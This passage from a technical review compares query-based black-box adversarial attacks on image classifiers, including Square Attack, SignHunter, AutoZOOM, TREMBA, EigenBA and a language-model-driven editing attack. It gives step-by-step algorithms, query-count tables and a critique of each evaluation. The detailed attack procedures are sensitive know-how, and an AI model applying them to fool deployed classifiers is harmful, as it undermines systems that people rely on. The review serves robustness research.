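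Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Dataset and norm | SignHunter | Bandits | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0%, 11 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 235 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4%, 1,064 | 59%, 673 | 63%, 361 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 7%, 121 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 313 |
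| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 21%, 692 | 39%, 1,202 | 67%, 497 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2%, 579 | 7%, 1,010 | 26%, 1,536 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 23%, 1,986 | 11%, 1,636 | 42%, 1,394 |

They also tested ZO-SignSGD, which estimates a gradient from random directions and steps along its signs. From all these results, they conclude that SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often than the earlier attacks combined and uses 2.5 times fewer queries, if each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

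"Combined" seems to mean a hypothetical attack with the lowest failure rate and the lowest mean query count of the three other attacks in each setting. Averaging over the six settings gives both figures. No real attack did as well as this hypothetical one, so the comparison is demanding. But most of SignHunter's advantage comes from the two datasets with small images. On ImageNet, with failures counted as 10,000 queries, SignHunter averaged 767 queries under ℓ∞, against 1,639 for Bandits, but 3,829 under ℓ2, against 2,556 for Bandits.

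Bandits probably also had poor settings on the small images. It failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, whereas Ilyas and colleagues reported failure rates between 0.6% and 18% on three CIFAR-10 networks. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings worked badly in their software, so they retuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss that is highest when every pixel is the same mid-grey. A network's loss is far less regular, so settings tuned on the artificial loss may not suit it. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Bandits failed on 7% of images, close to the 4.6% in its original paper, so that comparison is more trustworthy.

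SignHunter does worse under ℓ2 because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it can't concentrate the change where it would have the most effect. With an ℓ2 limit of 5, each value in an Inception-v3 image can change by only 5/√268,203, or just under 0.01, which is about a fifth of the ℓ∞ limit.

SignHunter may benefit from the data prior, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it as using no prior. Its blocks are runs of consecutive numbers, so if the software stores an image row by row, the first blocks are horizontal bands of neighbouring pixels. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly leave open whether grouping the pixels by image content would save more queries.

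### Square Attack: random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, grouped pixels into squares and placed the squares at random. Their attack is a form of random search, an old optimization method that proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. The ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour gets +ε or −ε at random.
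2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each colour, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
4. Query the target model. Keep the new square if the loss has improved, and otherwise restore the old values.
5. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

In untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack tries to lower the margin below zero, at which point the classifier is wrong.

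On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 67 pixels wide for Inception-v3. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The squares are 24 pixels wide after 200 queries and 4 pixels wide at the end. Large squares change the loss quickly at first, but later they would overwrite too much of the perturbation that already works. The schedule stretches with the budget, so raising the limit to 20,000 queries also changes the square sizes used in the first 10,000.

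The ℓ2 version of Square Attack can't set every value to its extreme because all the pixels share one limit. Instead, it moves some of the perturbation from one window to another.

### Why squares, and why one sign per colour

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because of how convolutional networks process an image. The early layers apply small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, at every position. A change has its full effect on a filter only if it covers the filter's whole window. They show that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most such windows. For example, 36 pixels arranged as a 6 × 6 square contain 16 windows of 3 × 3, while a 3 × 12 strip contains ten. If the 36 pixels are scattered, they usually contain none.

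Using one sign for the whole square relies on the data prior, as the blocks in Parsimonious do. If the gradient entries in a 24 × 24 square were all equal, a single sign would change the loss about 24 times as much as independent random signs would.

Square Attack starts with stripes because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this kind of pattern. In tests of how much each design choice matters, run on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, every version of the attack succeeded on all images within 10,000 queries.

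| Pixels changed together | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | independent | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

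Changing a square instead of scattered pixels had the largest effect, cutting the mean number of queries from 339 to 73. Rectangles did almost as well, so keeping the pixels together seems to matter more than the exact shape. Using one sign per colour within the square roughly halved the mean. The stripes mainly helped on easy images, cutting the median from 26 queries to 11 but the mean only from 91 to 73.

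Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges on smooth functions. Their proof is for a version that chooses the signs within the square independently, but using one sign per colour channel takes about half as many queries in practice.

### Results on three ImageNet classifiers

The main ℓ∞ test used untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. The VGG-16 network includes batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers.

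| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack used on average 1.8 to 3.1 times fewer queries than SignHunter, and about five times fewer than Bandits on Inception-v3. Its median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. An undefended network of this kind is therefore very easy to attack at ε = 0.05, and the median reflects the starting pattern more than the search.

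Square Attack's advantage was smaller under an ℓ2 limit of 5. On Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images and averaged 1,100 queries, compared with 9.8% and 1,486 for Bandits. The gap in failure rates was wider on ResNet-50 (0.7% against 6.8%) and VGG-16 (0.8% against 10.2%).

### How random search can beat gradient estimation

An attack can do better without estimating the gradient partly because, as in Parsimonious, the same query both tests a change and makes it. Half of Square Attack's successes on Inception-v3 took 24 queries or fewer in total, which is fewer than NES uses for a single step.

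However, random search doesn't get more information from each query. If the loss is linear, a query reveals the slope along one direction, just as a pair of NES queries does, and Square Attack uses only the sign of that slope. Its main advantage is that the directions it tries are more likely to align with the gradient. It doesn't need a surrogate to choose them because the regularity of images already makes squares a good guess.

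The ablation gives some idea of how much each factor contributes. With scattered pixels, independent signs and a random start, the attack used no prior, yet it averaged 393 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 727 for Bandits with both of its priors. Trying full-size changes directly therefore seems to save queries on its own, and using squares then cuts the number several-fold. This split is only rough because the two attacks also differ in their settings and loss functions.

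Full-size trials have another benefit, because they measure the loss at the image the attack would move to, including any curvature on the way.

SignHunter and Square Attack are both vulnerable because they rely on comparing two returned scores, and some defences try to disrupt this comparison by altering the model's outputs.

### The choice of loss

The loss function determines which changes the search keeps. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose this probability is 0.50 and the leading wrong class has 0.30. One change lowers the correct class to 0.40 and spreads the difference over hundreds of other classes, leaving the runner-up at 0.30. Another lowers the correct class only to 0.42 but raises the runner-up to 0.38. Cross-entropy ranks the first change higher, although the second brings the image much closer to a wrong label. The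 margin, which is the gap between the correct class and the leading wrong class, ranks the second higher because it reduces the gap to 0.04 rather than 0.10.

Tariolle and Yger call the resulting lack of direction class drift. Their remedy, Opportunistic Target Selection, is the same early switch to the leading wrong class that they tried with Bandits. The switch needs no extra queries because the target model has already returned the scores. In 4,500 runs, they tried every combination of attack, classifier and image without the switch, with it, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the untargeted attack had eventually reached.

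The switch helped most on ResNet-50, where it raised the success rate from 43% to 70% for SimBA and from 81% to 94% for Square Attack with cross-entropy, almost the same as with the oracle target. The choice of target class is crucial, since success fell to 14% and 53% with a random wrong class. But choosing the runner-up class on the original image worked nearly as well as exploring first, which suggests that the first query already provides most of the useful information.

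A separate test on ResNet-50, with a budget of 15,000 queries, compared the two losses in Square Attack:

| Loss | Switch | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Margin | no | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin | yes | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

With cross-entropy loss, the median query count rose after the switch because the attack now also succeeded on harder images. The switch did not help with the margin loss, which already includes the highest-scoring wrong class and updates it at every query, so there is no need to choose a target.

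Tariolle and Yger argue that the margin can't simply replace their method, because it requires logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. But the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

$$f_y-f_k=\log p_y-\log p_k .$$

An attacker who sees the probabilities can therefore compute the margin exactly. The switch is more useful when the service returns a ranking of the classes without all the probabilities, or when the loss is hard to change in existing code.

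The switch didn't help Bandits. Tariolle and Yger's explanation is that gradient estimation already supplies a direction. This is less convincing, because Bandits normally estimates the gradient of cross-entropy, the same loss that causes drift in random search.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin did worse than cross-entropy in targeted attacks, so they used cross-entropy there instead. One possible reason is that a targeted margin only compares the chosen class with its strongest rival and ignores progress against the others.

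For untargeted attacks, the loss can matter as much as the search method. Changing the loss moved Square Attack's success rate by 13.7 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the attacks in the ImageNet table above. Some of Square Attack's published lead may therefore come from its loss, and a fair comparison would run every attack with the same loss.

### From squares to strokes

Random search also works for visible changes that lie outside the ε-ball but cover only a small part of the image. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses it to change a few pixels, a single patch or a frame around the picture, again without a surrogate.

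*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds the perturbation from thin, rotated rectangles that paint over the image. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide, and about 21 of the wider strokes cover 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The attack first adds strokes one by one, trying 25 random combinations of position, angle and colour for each and keeping the best. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one at a time, tries 25 replacements and keeps any that improves the result.

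The second phase matters most when the area is small. On ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Replacing the rectangle with a circle or ellipse of similar area also worked well.

Gupta and colleagues reran two rival attacks on ResNet-50 with the same images and hardware as STROKE, a budget of 10,000 queries and about 2% coverage. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with a mean of 796 queries, counting each failure as 10,000. IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, reached 95.8% with 839 queries, and the patch version of Sparse-RS reached 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE used only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT but took much less computing time, at 0.22 seconds per image against 22.53.

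The areas don't match exactly, however. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage over the batch reaches the limit, so a single image can exceed it. STROKE also doesn't do better in every targeted attack. On ResNet-50 at 2%, it succeeded on 43.0% of images, compared with the 57.8% reported for IMPACT in its own paper.

In untargeted attacks, STROKE minimizes the probability of the original class, the kind of objective that led to drift in Tariolle and Yger's tests. Using the margin instead would be a simple change and might save more queries, particularly on hard images.

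## AutoZOOM and TREMBA: searching in a low-dimensional code

Tiles, blocks and squares reduce the number of values the attacker must choose by treating neighbouring pixels alike. AutoZOOM and TREMBA reduce it with a trained decoder, which turns a short vector, the latent code, into a full-size perturbation. The attacker searches for a good code instead of choosing pixel values directly. AutoZOOM's decoder is trained to reconstruct photographs, while TREMBA's is trained to fool surrogate models. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, TREMBA needed roughly a tenth as many queries as NES, and AutoZOOM did far worse than NES.

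### AutoZOOM's two decoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt images are as close as possible to the originals. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, trained autoencoders on unlabelled images and used the decoder *D* to make perturbations. The attacker queries the target model at

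$$x' = x + D(\delta')$$

and adjusts only the code δ′. Training takes place once, before the attack, and needs no queries to the target.

AutoZOOM's other decoder needs no training. It treats the code as a small image and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. ZOO had already used this method. With either decoder, the code has 14 × 14 numbers for an MNIST digit, a quarter as many as in the original image, and 8 × 8 × 3 for a CIFAR-10 image, a sixteenth as many. For Inception-v3, it has 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072 numbers, just over 1% of the number in the full image.

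A decoder trained on photographs might help produce good perturbations because, as Tu and colleagues point out, successful perturbations often contain a faint pattern resembling the target class. But its training doesn't reward it for producing patterns that change a classifier's output.

### One random probe per step

AutoZOOM doesn't work inside a fixed ε-ball. Like ZOO, it minimizes the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus λ times a loss, which reaches zero once the target model gives the chosen label. Call this combined objective *f*. To estimate its slope, AutoZOOM averages *q* random probes of the code:

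$$\hat g = \frac{b}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{f(\delta'+\beta u_j)-f(\delta')}{\beta}\,u_j ,$$

where the *u*ⱼ are random unit vectors, β is small and *b* sets the scale. Each iteration takes *q* + 1 queries.

The attack uses one probe per iteration (*q* = 1) until it first succeeds, so each iteration takes only two queries. It can then raise *q* to get better estimates and shrink the perturbation further. In the ImageNet tests, values of *q* above 4 brought little extra benefit.

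Tu and colleagues support this design with a bound on the estimate's mean squared error. For small *q*, the best scale is *b* ≈ *q*, and the bound is then about four times the squared length of the gradient. Guessing zero would give an error of just the squared length, so the bound doesn't show that the estimate is better than guessing zero. A better argument for *q* = 1, which also applies to Bandits, is that many rough steps can get as far as a few accurate ones for the same number of queries.

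### AutoZOOM's results against ZOO

The main ImageNet test used targeted attacks against Inception-v3 on 50 images. The last column gives the mean number of queries needed to bring the perturbation below a fixed ℓ2 limit.

| Attack | Decoder | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean queries to reach the ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | interpolation | 76% | 2,226,405 | 2,296,294 |
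| ZOO | autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 1,613,078 |
| AutoZOOM | interpolation | 100% | 14,229 | 15,064 |
| AutoZOOM | autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 14,915 |

AutoZOOM with the autoencoder needed about 165 times fewer queries than standard ZOO. A smaller search space can't explain the reduction, because all four attacks searched a 3,072-dimensional space. The learned decoder can't explain much of it either, because it saved AutoZOOM only 5% of queries compared with interpolation. That is a weak result given that the decoder was trained under favourable conditions, on about 9,000 images from the same ten classes as the attacked images and the target labels.

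Almost all of the saving comes from using fewer queries per iteration. ZOO uses 256 queries per iteration to measure 128 entries of the gradient, whereas AutoZOOM uses two. Dividing the mean query counts by these numbers gives about 8,700 iterations for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM with interpolation, so the attacks needed a similar number.

This is odd, because ZOO's steps should be much better. By the √(*k*/*d*) rule, 128 of 3,072 entries give a cosine of about 0.20, against 0.018 for one random direction. The settings may partly explain the result. Both attacks used the same learning rate, but ZOO changes only 128 numbers per iteration, while AutoZOOM changes all of them. Both also multiplied λ by ten after every 1,000 iterations without success, which takes 256,000 queries for ZOO and 2,000 for AutoZOOM. ZOO might have closed part of the gap with larger steps and faster increases in λ.

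The learned decoder helped more on small images. With the initial λ set to 10, it cut the mean number of queries for targeted attacks from 612 to 510 on MNIST and from 624 to 259 on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues still recommend interpolation as the practical choice for testing a model because it needs no training.

Reducing the dimension matters on large images, whichever decoder is used. Tu and colleagues compared AutoZOOM's autoencoder version with the same attack on full-size perturbations. The autoencoder version used 35–40% fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% fewer on ImageNet, where the full-size attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

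### TREMBA: a decoder trained to fool surrogates

Huang and Zhang kept the encoder and decoder but changed what they learn. In their attack, TREMBA, the encoder *E* turns an image into a code *z*, and the decoder turns the code into the perturbation

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\tanh\big(D(z)\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every code gives a perturbation inside the ℓ∞ ball and the attack never has to project it back. Where the decoder's output is large in magnitude, the pixel value changes by almost +ε or −ε, which puts the perturbation close to a vertex of the ball.

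During training, the two networks see ordinary images and learn to fool a surrogate model. For a targeted attack on class *t*, they minimize the hinge loss

$$\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t}F_s(x+\delta)_j-F_s(x+\delta)_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where *F*ₛ(·)ⱼ is the surrogate's raw score for class *j*. The difference inside is the amount by which the strongest rival leads the chosen class. It turns negative once the surrogate predicts *t*, and the loss keeps falling until *t* leads by κ. (In an untargeted attack, the difference is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.)

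The margin κ is meant to help perturbations transfer. With κ = 0, training would stop improving a perturbation once it barely fooled the surrogate, and such a perturbation could easily fail on a network with a different decision boundary. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200, a margin so large that training probably seldom reaches it.

To attack an image, TREMBA then runs NES on the code:

1. Compute the starting code *z*₀ = *E*(*x*), decode it and query the target model. Stop if this already succeeds.
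2. Draw 20 codes ν₁, …, ν₂₀ from a normal distribution centred on the current *z*, with standard deviation σ.
3. Decode each one, add the perturbation to the image and query the target. Compute the hinge loss *L*ₖ from the scores.
4. Estimate the slope of the loss with respect to the code:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{20\,\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{20}L_k\,(\nu_k-z).$$

5. Move the code to *z* − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

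The surrogate plays no part in this stage. All the information about it is in the encoder and decoder, whose weights stay fixed.

For ImageNet, the encoder halves the width and height of a 224 × 224 image four times and ends with eight channels. The code therefore has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers, instead of the image's 150,528. By the √(*k*/*d*) rule, 20 random directions give a cosine of about 0.11 with the gradient in the code's space, compared with 0.012 in pixel space.

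### TREMBA's results on undefended models

Huang and Zhang trained the generator (the encoder and decoder together) on 49,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and tested the attacks on the remaining 1,000. The surrogate combined VGG16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. Huang and Zhang used VGG19, ResNet-34, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 as targets. They set ε to 0.03125 and the budget to 50,000 queries per image, and tuned the learning rate of every attack.

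The next table covers targeted attacks whose target label is "tench", a freshwater fish. The query averages include the same penalty for failed attacks as in the MNIST test, and this penalty accounts for most of AutoZOOM's averages.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.86%, 12,283 | 93.89%, 14,418 | 95.65%, 12,538 | 97.76%, 10,276 |
| NES from surrogate's image | 96.26%, 6,854 | 95.97%, 8,737 | 96.59%, 8,627 | 98.04%, 9,375 |
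| AutoZOOM | 25.80%, 40,195 | 26.25%, 39,681 | 31.98%, 37,628 | 27.03%, 39,689 |
| P-RGF from surrogate's image | 98.06%, 2,262 | 93.61%, 6,309 | 94.69%, 7,263 | 91.60%, 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 98.47%, 853 | 96.38%, 1,206 | 98.50%, 1,124 | 99.16%, 1,210 |

TREMBA had the highest success rate on all four networks and used 8 to 14 times fewer queries than NES. It also beat Parsimonious, which averaged between 6,970 and 9,767 queries.

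Untargeted attacks are easier. Every attack in the next table succeeded on more than 99% of images, except AutoZOOM, which succeeded on 94–96%. The table lists mean query counts, adjusted in the same way.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 924 | 1,255 | 1,235 | 872 |
| NES from surrogate's image | 441 | 827 | 838 | 733 |
| AutoZOOM | 5,184 | 3,754 | 4,567 | 4,213 |
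| P-RGF from surrogate's image | 130 | 371 | 806 | 522 |
| TREMBA | 88 | 183 | 172 | 61 |

On MNIST, where P-RGF often failed, TREMBA averaged 1,064, 1,359 and 470 queries on the three target networks, about half as many as the next-best attack on each.

AutoZOOM performed poorly in this comparison, although its own paper reported a 100% success rate. Tu and colleagues put no fixed limit on the perturbation when they counted successes, whereas Huang and Zhang let no pixel value change by more than 0.03125. Huang and Zhang also removed AutoZOOM's adaptive number of probes so that every attack would use the same sample size. When they raised ε to 0.05, AutoZOOM's success rate rose to 51–60% for targeted attacks and above 99% for untargeted ones. Its smooth perturbations seem to require larger pixel changes than a tight ℓ∞ limit allows.

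TREMBA also performed well with other settings. A generator trained at ε = 0.03125 still worked at 0.05, where the targeted attack averaged between 224 and 443 queries. When the sample size was changed from 20 to values between 10 and 50, the untargeted attack on DenseNet121 averaged between 150 and 299 queries. Surrogate-initialised NES averaged at least 639 queries in the same test.

### Where the savings come from

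TREMBA differs from plain NES in three ways. It searches over fewer variables, starts from a perturbation that already fools the surrogates, and can only produce perturbations similar to those that fooled them. The experiments partly separate the effects of these differences.

A short code saves queries only if it still contains perturbations that fool the target. AutoZOOM's code has 3,072 numbers, only about twice as many as TREMBA's, but the attack did worse than NES on full-size images. When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 numbers, and repeated the untargeted attacks, the success rate fell to 64–72% and the adjusted query average rose about fourfold. As the code shrinks, a decoder trained to reconstruct photographs loses many of the perturbations that would fool the target.

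They also started P-RGF from the surrogate's image and drew its tiled random directions in fewer dimensions. They report no improvement. The attack did need more queries on three targets, but on DenseNet121 the average fell from 806 to 610.

The starting point explains part of TREMBA's advantage over NES. In the targeted test, NES needed 1.1 to 1.8 times fewer queries when it began from an adversarial image made on the surrogates. TREMBA needed 7 to 8 times fewer queries than this version of NES, so most of its advantage must come from something else, unless its starting point is far better than the one NES was given.

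For untargeted attacks, its starting point may well be that good. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA averaged only eight queries on VGG19 and MobileNetV2. An attack counts as one query if the starting perturbation already fools the classifier, and otherwise needs at least 20 more, so the starting perturbation must have succeeded on more than 60% of images. These attacks therefore relied mostly on transfer and did little searching. The targeted attack on VGG19 averaged 853 queries, or about 43 steps, so it relied much more on the search.

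Two tests could isolate the effect of the starting point: running NES on the pixels, starting from TREMBA's first perturbation, or running TREMBA from a random code. The paper includes neither.

The patterns in TREMBA's code are probably the main reason it does better in targeted attacks. AutoZOOM and TREMBA both estimated slopes from 20 random samples at each step and used codes of similar size, but their success rates on VGG19 were 26% and 98%. Their network architectures and starting points also differed, but the training objective is the most obvious reason for such a large gap. Enlarged pictures of the perturbations support this. Perturbations aimed at "tench" contain shapes like fish scales, those aimed at birds contain feathers, and those aimed at a snake contain shapes like parts of its body. Different classifiers presumably rely on features like these to recognize the class, so a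 pattern that works on one has a good chance of working on another.

P-RGF, started from the surrogate's image, needed 2.7 times as many queries as TREMBA on VGG19, which closely resembles one of the surrogates, but 8.3 times as many on MobileNetV2, which doesn't. The surrogate's gradient becomes less useful as the target differs more from the surrogate, while TREMBA's code was almost equally useful on all four targets.

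### What TREMBA needs in advance

TREMBA needs only one generator for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks need a separate one for each target class. Each of these trains for 500 passes over the 49,000 images, and an attacker who wanted to target any ImageNet class would need 1,000 generators. Huang and Zhang suggest a single generator that takes the class as an extra input, but leave it to later work. They tested six target classes, all animals: a tench, three birds, a chameleon and a snake. Classes without such distinctive textures might be harder to imitate.

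Two of the targets, VGG19 and ResNet-34, are also deeper versions of the surrogates VGG16 and ResNet-18. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, because the savings over surrogate-initialised NES were about as large on DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. But all eight networks are convolutional and were trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 classes. Jalwana and colleagues object that knowing the target's training data makes transfer attacks look better than they are, and this objection applies to TREMBA as well.

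### Searching without training: the Adversarial Eigen Attack

An attacker can also get a small set of useful directions directly from a surrogate. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, assume that the attacker has a trained network but no images for further training. Their attack, EigenBA, keeps the surrogate's lower layers *h*, which turn an image into a list of features, and discards the top layer, which turns those features into class scores.

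Suppose the target model's output depends on the image only through these features, so that it equals *g̃*(*h*(*x*)) for some unknown function *g̃*. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$J^{\top}\,\nabla\tilde g ,$$

where *J*, the Jacobian, lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The attacker can compute *J* from the surrogate, and only ∇*g̃* is unknown. If ∇*g̃* could point anywhere, the best directions to try are those that change the features most for their length. These are the top singular vectors of *J*. The first is the unit vector *q* with the largest ‖*Jq*‖, and each later one has the largest effect among directions whose effects on the features are at right angles to all the earlier ones.

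EigenBA tries these directions in order. For each one, it subtracts a small multiple of the direction from the image, queries the target and keeps the change if the correct class becomes less probable. Otherwise, it tries adding the same multiple. After trying the top directions, it recomputes *J* at the new image.

In the ImageNet test, the surrogate was ResNet-18 and the target was ResNet-50. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, EigenBA's untargeted attack averaged 518 queries over all 1,000 images, compared with 1,056 for a version of SimBA that tries smooth wave patterns. For targeted attacks, the averages were 4,140 and 5,437. The two methods had almost the same success rates. But EigenBA's perturbations were larger in the ℓ2 norm, by 17% for untargeted attacks and 20% for targeted ones, so some of its saving in queries came from making more visible changes.

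The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing. The surrogate was trained on CIFAR-100, a different dataset with 100 classes, so its class scores would have been of no direct use in attacking the target. EigenBA still averaged 99 queries, compared with 440 for SimBA, and its perturbations were 18% shorter. A network's features can evidently be useful even when its labels don't match the target's.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how good the surrogate has to be by setting a random share of the weights to zero in a copy of the CIFAR-10 target. With 70% of the weights left, EigenBA needed 195 queries, still less than half as many as SimBA. With 60% left it needed 382, but its perturbations were about a third longer than SimBA's. With 50% left it needed 700 and succeeded on only 92% of images, so using a surrogate that poor was worse than using none. Zeroing weights in a copy of the target may not reproduce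 the ways an independently trained network would differ from it.

### Codes for images, perturbations and adversarial features

TREMBA's code is much shorter than the image, so its decoder necessarily shrinks the search space. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) instead searches in a code as long as the image. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that turns random normal noise into realistic images and can run backwards. The attack runs the flow backwards to find the original image's code, then uses NES to move the centre of a normal distribution around that code until images decoded from its samples fool the target. It projects each decoded image back into the ε-ball.

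The flow trains only on clean images and needs no surrogate classifier. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that images from a similar dataset also work. They mainly wanted to produce adversarial images that are hard for detectors to distinguish from clean ones, and the flow helps because its changes follow the structure of the picture. But AdvFlow has none of TREMBA's three advantages in full. Its code is as long as the image, so by the √(*k*/*d*) rule it gives no saving in dimension, and the flow has learned nothing about fooling classifiers.

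CG-Attack, from Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, uses a flow to model perturbations instead of images. The flow takes the clean image as an extra input and turns normal noise into perturbations that are likely to fool a classifier on that image. Training it on finished adversarial examples would mean making a great many of them. Feng and colleagues instead draw random perturbations inside the ε-ball, compute the surrogate's attack loss for each and train the flow to give a perturbation η a probability proportional to

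$$e^{-\lambda\,\mathcal L(\eta,\,x)} .$$

A perturbation that comes closer to fooling the surrogate has a lower loss and so gets a higher probability.

The flow's weights stay fixed during the attack, like those of TREMBA's decoder. The attacker uses queries to learn only the mean and spread of the flow's input noise. Feng and colleagues call this a partial transfer. The surrogates determine which perturbations are plausible for an image, and the attacker uses the target's outputs to decide which of them to favour, which leaves some room to correct for differences between the surrogates and the target.

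According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), DifAttack (2024) trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to split the code into one part that holds the image's appearance and another that holds what makes it adversarial. The attack then changes only the adversarial part. This should avoid wasting queries on changes in appearance that don't affect the label, but the training pairs have to come from attacks on surrogate models.

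### Searching over editing instructions

Song and colleagues' Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) searches over editing instructions in ordinary language instead of a learned code. It looks for one, such as a change of weather, that makes the target misclassify the picture. A language model proposes one instruction each for the background, the weather and the material or colour of surfaces. An image editor applies them, and the target's scores show which edit came closest to success. ASA then combines instructions and keeps a combination if it raises the score of the leading wrong class relative to the correct one. The language model receives the results and proposes new instructions in the next round. It also checks that the edit in every successful image looks plausible and that the main object is still there.

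Song and colleagues compared ASA with the earlier attacks on 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, with a budget of only 100 queries. The comparison includes MCG-Attack, an extension of CG-Attack whose generator learns from many surrogates how to adapt to a new one. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, Swin is a transformer, and MambaVision is a state-space model, a more recent type of network. The percentages are success rates.

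| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision | Training before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 11 minutes |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 82 minutes |
| CG-Attack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 4.3 hours |
| MCG-Attack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 19.3 hours |
| ASA | 94.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 77.9% | none |

ASA's lead doesn't mean that it is better at the same task, because its edits have no ε limit. It can replace the whole background, which gives an attacker far more freedom than changing each pixel value slightly. On a perceptual similarity scale with a maximum of 1, ASA's images scored 0.78 to 0.80, while those of the four other attacks scored 0.93 to 0.98. The last column lists "none" for ASA because it needs no training of its own, but it relies on a large language model and an image editor that others have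 already trained at great expense.

The comparison is more informative about the older attacks. AdvFlow, which learns nothing about classifiers, did worst on every network in the table. The three attacks that learn from surrogates did much better on ResNet-50, but their success rates on Swin and MambaVision were at most about half as high. TREMBA's code had transferred well between families of convolutional networks, so the drop suggests that learned codes may transfer less easily to newer designs. However, the limit of 100 queries gives these attacks little chance to adapt, and some might recover with more.

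Song and colleagues also tested whether instructions can be reused, much as TREMBA reuses one decoder for every image. They applied instructions that had worked on one image of a class, unchanged, to 50 new images of that class. On average, the 11 target models misclassified 42–44% of the edited images, depending on which model the instructions came from. With simpler prompts, written without ASA's categories and feedback, they misclassified 27–31%. These figures appear to include images that the target would have misclassified without any edit, so the instructions probably caused only some of these errors.

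## Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack: learning from attacks on other models

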